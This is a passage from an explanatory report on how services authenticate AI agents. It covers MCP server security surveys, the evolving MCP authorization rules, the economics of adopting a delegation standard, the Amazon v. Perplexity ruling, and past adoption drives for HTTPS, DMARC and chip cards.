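|---|---|---|
| No sign of open client registration | 1,310 | 1,118 |
| Duplicates of other servers | 387 | 731 |
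| No login required after all | 32 | 699 |
| Registration address did not work | 50 | 649 |
| Connection or other failures | 207 | 442 |
| Restricted by a company's access controls | 316 | 126 |
| Sent back a reply without involving a user | 7 | 119 |

All 119 had at least one flaw. Zhou and colleagues report 325 flaws in total, although their counts for the nine types of flaw add up to 335. They sort the types into four categories:

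| Category | Example | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Client registration | Anyone can register software with any return address | 115 (96.6%) |
| Clients on users' own machines | The server does not insist on protection against stolen codes | 102 (85.7%) |
| Common OAuth mistakes | The server sends a code to an address that the client never registered | 34 (28.6%) |
| Connections to a further service | An attacker can alter the return address on the way | 18 (15.1%) |

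The codes in the table are the short codes that an agent platform exchanges for a token after the user approves. OAuth has a safeguard called PKCE, in which the platform creates a secret before the login and sends only a hash of it. The platform must later send the secret itself to get the token, so someone who steals only the code can't use it. On 81 of the 119 servers, a client could skip this safeguard or switch to a weaker form. On 72, the consent page did not show where the code would be sent.

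The last category looks rare partly because only 81 of the servers connect to another service, as a Notion MCP server does when it logs in to Notion for the user. Of those 81 servers, 18 are affected, or more than a fifth.

These results don't show that all 2,428 OAuth servers have a flaw, or that 96.6% of them have a faulty registration process. Zhou and colleagues kept only servers with open registration, because they would have had to register by hand at each of the others. The 1,310 servers they left out at that step may have no registration form to abuse, and the 316 servers behind company access controls may be more carefully run than the ones that remained.

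People can also disagree about what counts as a flaw. The most common one, on 114 servers, was that a stranger could register any return address. Open registration is meant to let unfamiliar software connect, and a server that accepts only approved addresses gives up some of that openness. An attacker also has to persuade a user to open a link and approve the request. The flaw is still a real danger, though. Seven of the nine entries the team obtained in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities concern it, including one for a server that gives programming tools access to a company's error reports. The result for clients on users' own machines is harder to attribute to the selection, since a server can fail to require PKCE regardless of how its clients register.

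### Code, companies and a later scan

Other counts give quite different figures. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) collected README files, which explain how to install and use a program, from 5,205 public code repositories. Skverer wrote it for Astrix, a security company that sells tools for managing the kinds of credentials the report counts. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server. A language model read the files and sorted the credentials they mentioned. About 53% of servers relied on API keys or other long-lived tokens, 8.5% used OAuth, and the model could not classify another 26.4%.

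Skverer's 8.5% and the 30.45% in Zhou and colleagues' live scan measure different things. Skverer looked mostly at the credentials an MCP server uses to reach another service, such as a key for GitHub, while Zhou and colleagues looked at what a stranger has to present to the MCP server itself. Many of the servers in public repositories also run on the user's own computer, where an outside scan can't find them. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, these local servers should take credentials from their environment (settings on the computer where they run) instead of using the protocol's OAuth procedure. Skverer found that 79% of API keys reached the server this way. That follows the rules for local servers, although a long-lived key in a settings file is still easy to steal.

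Bloomberry (2026) tried to count only servers that companies run for outside users, by looking for web addresses beginning with "mcp." at 2 million companies. The count rose from 425 at the end of August 2025 to 1,412 in February 2026. Of the servers whose login requirements Bloomberry could determine, 38.7% required no login.

This figure is close to the 40.55% in the broader scan, which suggests that companies do little better than hobbyists. Most of these companies are small (81% employ fewer than 200 people), and some of the servers may be unfinished test versions. Bloomberry counted a server as open if a stranger could connect and see its list of tools, but such a server may still require a login to run them. Still, the tools on open servers included "create_refund" at a payments provider and "create_transfer" at a financial technology company. At one financial company, a call without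 a login returned what looked like account data, though the data may have been made up for testing.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. This figure is inflated because the test included only servers that completed the opening exchange without asking for credentials, which excluded many of those most likely to use OAuth. Servers without OAuth also aren't necessarily open to everyone, since they may require an API key. Only one of Padilla's scans counted the servers that offered tools without requiring any credentials, and it found 106 out of 464 (23%).

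| Study | What it examined | No credentials needed | OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 40.55% | 30.45% |
| Skverer | README files from 5,205 repositories | About 12% | 8.5% |
| Bloomberry | 1,412 company servers | 38.7% of those it could classify | Not reported |
| Padilla | 414 live servers, from a pool of 640 | 23% in one scan of 464 | 8.2% |

Padilla's scans also show how quickly such counts go out of date. Of the 464 servers that responded on 21 July, 193 had stopped responding three days later. Many were probably short-lived experiments. The servers with the most dangerous tools stopped responding less often (9 of 41).

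### What MCP has required

Developers built these servers while the rules were changing. The changelog from Model Context Protocol (2025) dates the first authorization rules to March 2025, and Zhou and colleagues trace the changes up to November of that year. With the latest version, the history is:

| Version | Main rules on authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication for remote servers |
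| March 2025 | First framework, based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of OAuth; open registration recommended |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server a token is for, and servers must check the audience |
| November 2025 | Metadata documents preferred to open registration; clients can request more permissions as they need them |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorization server sent a reply; open registration deprecated |

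According to the June 2025 changelog from Model Context Protocol (2025), clients must name the server to prevent malicious servers from obtaining tokens. Open registration, the source of the most common flaw in the 119 servers, was an official recommendation when many developers were writing their first remote servers. It may remain for some time, because a policy that Model Context Protocol (2026) announced with the July 2026 version requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it.

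Model Context Protocol (2025) added gradual permission requests in November 2025. These let users approve less at the start, but an agent's token can become broader with each new task. Suppose Dana's agent has a token for searching fares and tries to buy a ticket. The server can refuse and name the missing scope, "tickets:buy". The agent platform then asks for that scope together with every scope it requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs.

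The July 2026 check protects platforms that deal with many authorization servers, one of which may be malicious. The malicious server could trick a platform into sending it a code issued by rail.example's authorization server. To prevent this, the platform records which server it is using before it opens Dana's browser. When the code comes back, the platform stops if the server name in the reply doesn't match that record. But the rules only recommend that authorization servers include their name. If a server omits its name and never announced that it would send it, the platform continues without the check. Platforms must also keep the credentials they get from each authorization server separate and never use them at another, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026).

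Authorization as a whole is still optional. A remote server that supports it is advised, but not strictly required, to follow MCP's version.

MCP also has no settled way to identify the agent. In a roadmap dated 16 November 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that the rules assume a person with a browser is present to consent. Agents increasingly work for someone who is absent, or start helpers that should have less authority than the agents themselves. The maintainers write that existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens". They plan to work on agent identity, delegation and proof of possession, but describe the roadmap as current thinking, not a commitment. The next version was planned for December 2026 and is now due on 30 March 2027.

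### Announced support and actual use

Cross App Access, which lets an employer's login system approve an agent's access, has a fairly clear list of adopters. Okta (2026) announced more than 25 in June 2026. Only 12 were applications, such as Asana, Slack and Zoom, that would accept requests from agents. Most of the others were AI products that send requests or companies that supply software for the connection. When the MCP extension became stable that month, the Model Context Protocol project named seven servers that already supported it.

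By 24 August, the catalogue described in Okta (2026) had ready-made support for 14 products, including 11 applications that receive connections. Ten of those applications had been on the June list, and Notion was new. Serval and Zoom, both announced in June, were missing. According to WorkOS, Anthropic's Claude could connect to ten applications in this way when the feature became generally available, and Zoom was still "coming soon".

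About a dozen services is very few compared with the 2,428 OAuth servers in the live scan, but these are widely used business products. Canva, for example, says it is trusted by 95% of the Fortune 500. Okta reports that more than 20,000 customers have the product that now includes the feature and could turn it on, but neither of its announcements gives the number that have done so or the number of requests agents make through it. HubSpot, Ramp and Webflow are among the customers named as taking part in Anthropic's trial. The newer Workload Authorization Grant has only a few named adopters so far.

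The main supporters of Web Bot Auth are the large networks that filter traffic for websites. A great many websites use these networks, and all of them could in principle benefit. But a verified signature has no effect until a website has a rule that treats signed requests differently, and the networks' support does not show how many websites have such a rule.

Large companies back payment mandates, but there is less evidence that shops use them. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2. Mastercard has released Verifiable Intent for developers to try, but the release does not show that any shop checks a customer's limits.

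Download figures can also mislead. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's developer kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. This is good evidence that developers are building with MCP, but it does not show how many servers exist, because one project may download the same kit many times. It also does not show whether the finished servers check tokens.

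### Checks inside the service

None of these studies measures how many services read the identity of the agent making a request. An outside scan can detect whether a server requires a login, but usually not whether it reads the "act" field in a token, which identifies the agent, because a service that ignores the field may send the same reply as one that records it. To find out, a researcher would need valid tokens for the service and probably access to its logs.

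The closest evidence is a study by Huang and others, which Zhou and colleagues summarise. It found that MCP servers commonly save an authorization and reuse it for later calls, regardless of who makes them. If rail.example did this, another agent could buy a ticket using the approval Dana gave agent 4471.

The studies also leave out most of the checks that a service should make on Dana's token. The nine types of flaw in the test of 119 servers all concern how a client registers, gets the user's approval and obtains a token. The test did not cover whether the server then rejects a token that has expired, was issued for another service or does not cover the request. rail.example could have none of the nine flaws and still sell a 300-euro ticket to an agent whose token allows it to spend only 120 euros.

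All four studies count only MCP servers, but agents also reach services in other ways. Among the same 2 million companies, Bloomberry found 151,000 web addresses beginning with "api.", more than a hundred times the number beginning with "mcp.". Agents can use many of those interfaces too, often with a fixed key, as the PocketOS agent did at Railway. The studies also give every server equal weight, so a server with no users counts as much as Slack's. The share of servers that check a login may therefore differ greatly from the share of agents' requests that go through such a check.

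## Why is it hard to get services to adopt one standard?

rail.example can check a token in a few thousandths of a second, but its developers first have to write and test the software that does it. That work earns nothing until agents arrive with tokens the software can read. Agent platforms have the same difficulty from the other side, since there is little point in obtaining and protecting a special token for every agent if hardly any shop looks at it.

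Economists say a product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does. Two papers from 1985 set out much of the theory: *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* by Katz and Shapiro, and *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* by Farrell and Saloner.

### What adoption is worth to a service

Suppose that adopting a token format costs a service 4, in any unit of money, and yields 10 times the share of agents that carry the format. The figures are invented, and only their proportions matter. If s is the share of agents, adoption pays when:

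10s > 4, so s > 40%

If every agent carried the format, each service that adopted it would gain 10 at a cost of 4. But if no agent carries it yet, the first service to adopt it loses the 4.

Suppose agent platforms reason the same way and carry a format only if more than 40% of services check it. If 30% of each side has adopted the format, nobody else has a reason to adopt it, and those who have adopted it have a reason to stop maintaining the software. If 50% of each side has adopted it, everyone else has a reason to do so too. The same format can therefore end up being used by everyone or by no one, depending on how many adopt it at the start.

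Adoption also depends on how widely services expect a standard to be used. In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers choose according to how large they think each network will become. If rail.example and most other services expect 60% of agents to carry a format next year, they will build the check now, which gives platforms a reason to carry the format, and the expectation may come true. An expectation of 10% can also come true, because few services will build the check and platforms will have little reason to carry the format.

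Now suppose that two rival formats each have 35% of agents:

| Agents' formats | What the service adopts | Gain | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% use A, 35% use B | A or B | 3.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 35% use A, 35% use B | Both | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| 70% use one shared format | The shared format | 7 | 4 | +3 |

Seven agents in ten carry a token that a service could check, yet no service adopts either format. This result assumes that no agent carries both formats and that the second format costs as much to add as the first. If half the work on the first format could be reused, the second would cost 2 instead of 4, and a service that adopted both would gain 7 for a cost of 6. Rival formats therefore hinder adoption less when they share most of their parts.

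Farrell and Saloner modelled how an industry could stay with an old standard when every firm would prefer a new one. In their model, firms decide one after another. If they all know that everyone prefers the new standard, they all switch. The last firm would follow the others, so the firm before it can safely switch, and so on back to the first. But if firms are unsure what the others want, one that only mildly favours the change may wait for another to go first, and if they are all in that position, none of them switches. Talking to each other solves this problem if the firms want the same thing, but can make it worse if they don't.

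### Agents that can already get in

So far the example assumes that an agent without the right token can't buy anything. In practice, Dana's agent can use her password or a browser where she has logged in. Suppose that half of the 10 came from orders that agents could not otherwise place, and the other half from fewer thefts and disputes. If agents can place those orders anyway, only the second half is left:

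5s > 4, so s > 80%

Even the shared format at 70% now yields only 3.5 for a cost of 4. Impersonation is in effect a rival format that nearly every website already accepts. Fixed keys serve the same role inside companies. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, while 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

Real services vary much more than those in the example. A small shop can leave signature checks to a network such as Cloudflare. If that reduced the shop's cost to 1, adoption would be worthwhile above 10% in the original example, and above 20% if agents could already get in. This may be why the filtering networks added support for Web Bot Auth before it was a standard. Sellers of business software have a different reason to adopt a standard early, because their customers are the employers who want control over agents. Dana,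 by contrast, buys train tickets from rail.example and is unlikely to choose a railway by how it checks tokens.

### Four answers to the same problem

Several formats compete, and two of them are called AAuth, so a developer asked to support AAuth has to find out which one. Flanagan reviewed several of the competing formats after the IETF's November 2026 meeting.

| Proposal | Where it stood after the November meeting | What a service would need |
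|---|---|---|
| AIMS | Under development in the IETF's WIMSE working group | Existing standards, combined in a particular way |
| Hardt's AAuth | Input to work at the OpenID Foundation | A new protocol |
| Rosenberg and White's AAuth | Proposed extension of OAuth | OAuth and the extension |
| Capability tokens | Several separate proposals | Software that checks a chain of grants |

AIMS (AI Identity Management System) grew out of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. The best argument for it is cost. Many services already run OAuth, their developers know its tools, and attackers have had almost two decades to expose its weaknesses. A service that has most of the parts may be able to add the rest at relatively low cost.

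A plan for combining standards still leaves choices open, such as whether the agent's name goes in "client_id" or "act". Otsuka and colleagues also found in April that parts of the security discussion in AIMS were unwritten.

Hardt's AAuth is designed to handle agents that a service has not encountered before. Each agent has its own key, so a service can recognise it without the open registration that has caused trouble in OAuth. AAuth would be a departure from OAuth 2.0, which Hardt edited.

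Otsuka and colleagues argue more broadly that human identity systems cannot be extended to cover software that people can copy and reconfigure at will, and that identity for agents must be "designed from first principles". Their survey only partly supports this. Of the ten standards and guidelines they assessed, they rated one as ready for production, the existing WIMSE and SPIFFE method of giving running programs short-lived credentials. The worst gaps were in delegation through several agents, which is a reason to design something new for delegation, but not necessarily to replace the parts that already work.

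A better design can also be harder to get adopted. Suppose that a new protocol costs each service 7 and yields 14 times the share of agents that use it. If every agent used it, each service would gain 7 after costs, compared with 6 from the older format. But a service comes out ahead only if more than 50% of agents use the new protocol, compared with 40% for the older format. The older format could therefore win even though every service would be better off if all agents used the new one.

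Rosenberg and White extend OAuth, which lets a service keep control through its own authorization server. If an extension changes only how agents obtain a token, rail.example can update that server without changing its booking system. But OAuth already has many extensions. Each may be easy to add, but an agent and a service have to support the same ones.

Supporters of capability tokens, such as Niyikiza and Prakash, can argue that the tokens would help rail.example verify the authority of the checkout agent it has never dealt with, because the railway could check the whole chain of grants itself. But the supporters don't share one format, so a service that chose capability tokens would still have to choose a format.

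The four are only partial substitutes for one another. Flanagan separates the jobs a delegation system has to do, which include recording the agent's purpose, identifying the software, supplying evidence for a decision and applying a policy. A service might use AIMS to identify an agent and a capability chain to check what the agent may do. One standard would then be less likely to displace the others, but the service would have to build more software before receiving its first order.

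No proposal had become the common standard by the end of November. AIMS had the firmest position at the IETF because a working group had adopted it, but the group can still rewrite or drop it. The OAuth group also held online meetings in September, and planned more for October, to examine whether its long-standing assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. A service with a small budget has good reason to wait, because a check built this year may need rebuilding next year. Developers ran into this problem when MCP first recommended open registration and then deprecated it.

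### Who pays, and who gets to sign

The service pays for the software that checks tokens, but much of the benefit often goes to the user, who loses less if her agent makes a mistake. In the PocketOS case, only Railway could have issued a narrower token, but PocketOS and the car rental firms spent the weekend without their bookings. A service that bears little of the loss tends to spend too little on preventing it.

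The issuer, meanwhile, gains power over which agents can reach a service. Several of the designs give this role to a party close to the companies that promote them:

| Design | Promoted by | Who vouches for the agent or its permission |
|---|---|---|
| Cross App Access | Okta and other sellers of login software | The employer's identity provider |
| Workload Authorization Grant | Anthropic, OpenAI and sellers of login software | The agent platform |
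| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard | The card issuer, then the user |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Stripe |

Companies may favor different designs simply because each starts from the information it already has. An employer's login system has records of the staff, and a bank knows who holds the card. The effect on a common standard is the same whether or not self-interest is involved. Sellers of login software could all agree that services need signed evidence of permission and still object to a design in which AI companies sign it.

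Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility with their rivals, even where it would benefit society, while small firms tend to favour it. This suggests that large agent platforms are likely to resist a common standard. They already have the advantage in direct arrangements with services, and a common standard would let a new competitor reach the same services on its first day.

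### Sites that would rather not have agents

Some services don't want the AI agents that a standard would bring. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse, but Shopify, whose software runs other merchants' online shops, let it in. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects retailers to divide in roughly the same way. Retailers like Amazon want to keep human shoppers' attention because they can sell it to advertisers and use it to pitch extra products.

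A small calculation shows why two sensible shops might choose differently. Suppose that an order earns a shop 5 euros, and that advertisements and extras bring in another 3 when a person visits the site. An order from an agent is then worth 5 and an order from a person 8. If the shop blocks agents and a share r of their users come back to shop in person, blocking pays when:

8r > 5, so r > 62.5%

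Suppose a shop earns 5 euros on an order placed by an agent and 8 euros on one the customer places directly. If a big retailer blocks agents and 90% of the affected customers come back to order directly, it earns an average of 7.2 euros per blocked order. A little-known shop that gets back only 20% earns 1.6 euros. The big retailer therefore earns more by blocking agents, and the small shop by accepting them, even if both could check an agent's token perfectly and for free.

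Agents also add costs for sites that sell advertising. Amazon has argued that it must filter out views from AI traffic before it charges advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

Amazon's public objections to Muse are mostly about security and openness. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Meta never announced that Muse would visit the store, that the agent does not identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords because they go into secure storage. The two companies could both be right about the passwords, since Meta can store them without giving the model access. Amazon would still see only the customer's login.

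Delegation tokens would resolve these complaints, because Muse would identify itself and act with limited permission and no password. But they would not meet Amazon's other demand, that outside agents "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Amazon's spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which she said owe restaurants the same respect. Even if a token proves what Dana allows, the shop may not want her agent there.

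Amazon also complains that agents skip the personalised parts of its pages and show customers products chosen without regard to their shopping history. Whether this makes the service worse or better for customers may depend on how much of the page is there to sell them something. Perplexity takes the second view and accuses Amazon of putting advertisements and sponsored results ahead of efficient shopping, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*.

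Amazon has its own shopping agents, so it competes with the outside agents that want to use its site. Its Buy for Me feature completes purchases on other companies' sites. Amazon asks other agents to get permission first, but Gehan and McLaughlin report that some small retailers objected to finding their products listed in Amazon's search results without their permission. Amazon may eventually let outside agents in, since its chief executive told investors in October 2025 that the company was talking to possible partners.

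Those talks could as easily produce private deals as a common standard. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) lists, among other open questions, whether the big platforms will agree on rules for agents and how payment will work. The payment terms could well decide whether the platforms agree. For instance, if Amazon charged agent platforms for entry, it would need to recognise them, which would give it a reason to check tokens. The model above does not include this reason.

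### Amazon v. Perplexity

The lawsuit over Perplexity's Comet browser concerns whether a user's permission is enough for an agent to use a site. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, while Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and accept the site's decision on whether to allow them. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to send a browser name that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

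In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). By that reasoning, Dana's consent would never be enough on its own. The appeals court paused the injunction within days and threw it out on 4 August.

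The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The appeals judges reasoned that "whoever" means a person and that Comet's assistant is a tool, so the user was the one who accessed the store. The digital rights group EFF had made the same argument to the court. The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

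The judges had to address an earlier decision by the same court that supported the opposite result. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* had held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook, even though users had agreed. Ropes & Gray explains that the earlier judges focused on authorization and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's servers. In the Amazon case, Perplexity's servers had never contacted Amazon's.

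On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity and left its August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). This was the latest ruling in the case, which is back in the district court and has not reached a final judgment. Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law rather than hacking law.

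Contract claims have worked before. The data company hiQ won a ruling that collecting public LinkedIn pages was not hacking. LinkedIn then pursued it for breaking the site's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. In a footnote to the August ruling, the judges confirmed that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Those terms bind Dana, so a site could in principle pursue the customer as well as the company that made her agent.

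It is hard to say whether the law should support a site that wants to keep agents out. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, gives both sides in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Sites need some power to exclude visitors so they can fend off attacks, and Amazon had made its wishes perfectly clear. But if every site's terms had the legal force to exclude visitors, people could face serious liability just for failing to check whether they were allowed to visit, and site owners would probably claim more power than they need. A shared token format would ease the first concern by letting a site tell a customer's agent from an attacker, but it would not address the second.

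### The price of being recognised

The August ruling gives agent platforms a reason to prefer agents that impersonate users. Ropes & Gray advises developers that they face less risk under the anti-hacking law if the user's own device contacts the site than if the company's servers do. An agent that runs in Dana's browser, under her login, is therefore legally safer at a site whose operator doesn't want agents than one that connects from its platform's servers under its own name.

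Identification can cost a platform more than legal safety. Suppose that it gains 1 at every service that welcomes identified agents, perhaps because they meet fewer interruptions, and loses 4 at every service that uses the identification to shut them out. If w is the share of services that welcome them, identifying every agent pays when:

w > 4(1 − w), so w > 80%

The network model rests on the assumption that a platform gains whenever another service starts checking tokens. In this case, the platform gains only if that service then lets the agent in. Perplexity's refusal to send a recognisable browser name is consistent with this incentive, though it may also have had other motives.

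A platform could avoid the loss by identifying its agents only where they are welcome. For example, it might present delegation tokens to Shopify's merchants and use the customer's login everywhere else. Delegation could then spread among services that welcome agents without reaching the rest, and the operators most worried about agents would know less than others about the ones using their sites.

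## What has made services adopt shared security standards before, and could it work here?

Services have adopted shared security standards before, even when few of them had a reason to go first, usually because somebody changed their incentives. A charity made the work free, a company they depended on refused to deal with them until they adopted the standard, the card networks made them pay for fraud, or a regulator ordered them to adopt it.

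| Standard | What pushed services to adopt it | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted web pages (HTTPS) | Free certificates, then browser warnings | 30–45% of page loads in Chrome, 2015 | 95–99%, around 2020 |
| Chip cards in the United States | Fraud losses fell on the side without the chip | 392,000 merchant locations, September 2015 | 3.7 million, 2019 |
| Sender checks on email (DMARC) | Gmail and Yahoo required them for bulk mail | 27% of 1.8 million leading domains, 2023 | 48%, 2025 |
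| Open banking in Britain | A legal order and one common interface | No users, January 2018 | 15 million, July 2025 |
| Signed domain names (DNSSEC) | Very little | No .com names, 2010 | About 5% of .com names |

The figures count different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They do show that a sound standard can go almost unused for 15 years.

### A good standard that few adopted

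When Dana types rail.example, the domain name system gives her browser the network address to contact. DNSSEC adds signatures to the system's answers so that an attacker cannot send her to a false address. The IETF published the current form of DNSSEC in 2005. The operators of the system's top level began signing its records in July 2010, and .com followed in 2011.

A website owner who signs a domain name with DNSSEC gets little in return. Browsers don't show whether a name is signed, and HTTPS already prevents many of the same attacks. But a mistake can make the site unreachable. When the workplace chat company Slack tried to turn on DNSSEC in September 2021, some of its users could not connect for up to a day.

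Adoption was much higher in the Netherlands. The organisation that runs .nl gave the companies that sell names a discount for each signed name, and those companies signed their customers' names in bulk. More than half of .nl names are now signed. The technology is the same as under .com, so the discount and the bulk signing probably account for most of the difference. Under .com, no browser refused unsigned names, no rule changed who bore the losses, and few sellers had a financial reason to sign names.

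Delegation is in a similar position today, since Dana's agent can already get in with her password.

### Making the check cheap

A website that offers HTTPS needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular key belongs to its domain. Site owners used to buy certificates and install and renew them by hand. Let's Encrypt, a project of the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), issued its first free, automated certificate on 14 September 2015. It had issued a million certificates by March 2016 and was issuing a million a day by September 2018 (ISRG, 2025).

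Much of that growth came from companies that run websites for others. Squarespace and Shopify had built Let's Encrypt into their products, so a shop owner could get HTTPS without knowing what a certificate was. The two companies accounted for a large part of the first day on which Let's Encrypt issued a million certificates. Browsers did not yet recognise Let's Encrypt as an issuer, but most accepted its certificates from the start because IdenTrust, an established issuer, had vouched for it with a digital signature.

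Estimates of the change depend on which browser and users are counted. ISRG uses data from Firefox, where the worldwide share of encrypted connections rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, give the higher Chrome figures in the table. Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, puts the share at 39% when Let's Encrypt began. Browser makers were also pressing websites to adopt HTTPS, so Let's Encrypt was not the only cause of the increase, and Aas does not claim all the credit for it.

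For agents, Cross App Access comes closest to this approach. rail.example would have to change its authorization server, but its booking system would check the resulting token as it checks any other. According to WorkOS, the server must advertise that it accepts the new kind of grant, be able to look up client identifiers it did not issue, and keep a list of trusted issuers for each customer. Okta includes the feature in its core login plans at no extra cost. MCP's official developer kits for TypeScript, Python and C# support it. The maintainers of the Java kit turned down a contribution that would have added it, so a company that uses Java has to write that part itself.

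The design takes little work to adopt because the booking system does not change, but this also limits what the service gains. The employer's login system approves the connection, but that approval never reaches the booking system, which also cannot enforce a 120-euro limit because it has no code to read one. Cross App Access could therefore spread quickly and still leave most services unable to check what a user allowed.

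Networks such as Cloudflare could spread Web Bot Auth the way Shopify spread certificates, if they applied their signature checks to every customer's website by default. This should work about as well as it did for HTTPS, because in both cases software can test whether someone controls a domain or a key without any information about the business behind it. To enforce a price limit, however, the network would need to know what a ticket costs, whether the booking fee counts, and how many tickets Dana has already bought.

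The arrangement with IdenTrust may be easier to copy. A new agent platform could ask an issuer that services already trust to vouch for it, instead of approaching each service separately. But the issuer would be taking a risk for a possible competitor with no obvious reason to do so, as IdenTrust did.

### Making it a condition

Email had good sender checks long before most companies used them properly. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, and DKIM adds the domain's signature to each message. DMARC, which dates from 2012, ties these checks to the address the reader sees and lets the domain's owner say what should happen to mail that fails.

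In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would have to use all three from February 2024. Google defined a bulk sender as one that sends 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Senders that ignored the rules risked having their mail delayed or rejected. Google later reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%. The DMARC figures in the table come from EasyDMARC, which sells DMARC software.

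Many senders did only the minimum. Google's rules allow a DMARC policy of "none", with which a sender asks mail providers to take no action when a message fails the DMARC check. A sender can therefore count as an adopter while doing little to stop others from forging its address. If an agent platform required services to "support delegation", some might similarly accept a token naming the agent and then ignore the name.

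Google used its browser more gradually. According to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025), Chrome began marking unencrypted sites "Not Secure" in 2018, trying HTTPS first for typed addresses in 2021, and offering an optional warning before any unencrypted site in 2022. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced on 21 October that this warning is now on for everyone.

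Chrome could take the last step because few sites were still unencrypted. In a trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week. Thompson and colleagues also contacted the companies behind the most unencrypted traffic and found that for many of them the change wasn't especially hard but "simply has not received attention". A deadline can be enough to get such companies to switch.

MCP clients could not start with a warning as broad as Chrome's is now. A warning about every server that asks for no credentials would have applied to two in five servers in the live scan by Zhou and colleagues, most of them apparently harmless tests, and users would learn to click past it. A narrower warning would be more practical, such as one shown before an agent uses a tool that spends money or deletes data on a server with no login.

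Agent platforms also have less power over services than Gmail has over senders. A shop can't choose which email provider its customers use, so it has to meet Gmail's rules to reach those who use Gmail, but it can often do without orders from agents. Makers of business software want their products to work with Claude and ChatGPT, and would probably meet a reasonable condition for access. Amazon, which blocks outside agents, would lose nothing by failing to meet it. A platform that set strict conditions might lose users to a rival whose agent logs in as the user.

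### Moving the loss

Chip cards were common in Europe long before American shops accepted them. A magnetic stripe is easy to copy, while a chip produces a new code for each payment. But the bank that issued the card usually paid for counterfeit fraud in shops, so a shop that bought new terminals would mostly have been saving the bank money.

In August 2011, Visa announced that this would change on 1 October 2015, and the other large card networks set the same date. No law required shops to buy chip readers, but from then on, if a thief copied a chip card onto a magnetic stripe and used the copy at a shop without a chip reader, the loss fell on the shop's side. If the shop had a chip reader and the bank had issued a card without a chip, the bank paid.

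By Visa's count, the number of merchant locations that accepted chip cards rose more than ninefold in four years. Counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded fell by 87% between September 2015 and March 2019. Some criminals moved to online shopping, which doesn't use the chip. Petrol stations, whose pumps were expensive to replace, got repeated extensions until April 2021.

Small retailers fared worse. In 2016, a supermarket and a liquor store in Florida sued the card networks. They had bought chip readers but could not use them without certification, and meanwhile they were paying for fraud that the banks used to cover. Their complaint described dozens of disputed charges in the first few months, compared with a handful a year earlier.

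In online card payments, by contrast, the shop rather than the bank usually bears the loss when a customer denies having made a purchase. Card networks already let shops shift this loss through 3-D Secure, in which the bank asks the customer to confirm the payment. If she does, the bank generally bears the loss. A network could offer the same protection to shops that check an agent's signed mandate, which would give them a reward for checking rather than a new penalty for failing to check.

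Whether the reward is worth having depends on the size of the shop. Suppose that one agent order in 1,000 ends in a dispute over a 94-euro purchase, and that the check costs 15,000 euros a year to run:

| Shop | Agent orders a year | Losses avoided | Cost of the check | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rail.example | 200,000 | 18,800 euros | 15,000 euros | +3,800 euros |
| A small shop | 5,000 | 470 euros | 15,000 euros | −14,530 euros |

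The small shop would adopt the check only if its payment processor ran it for many shops at once.

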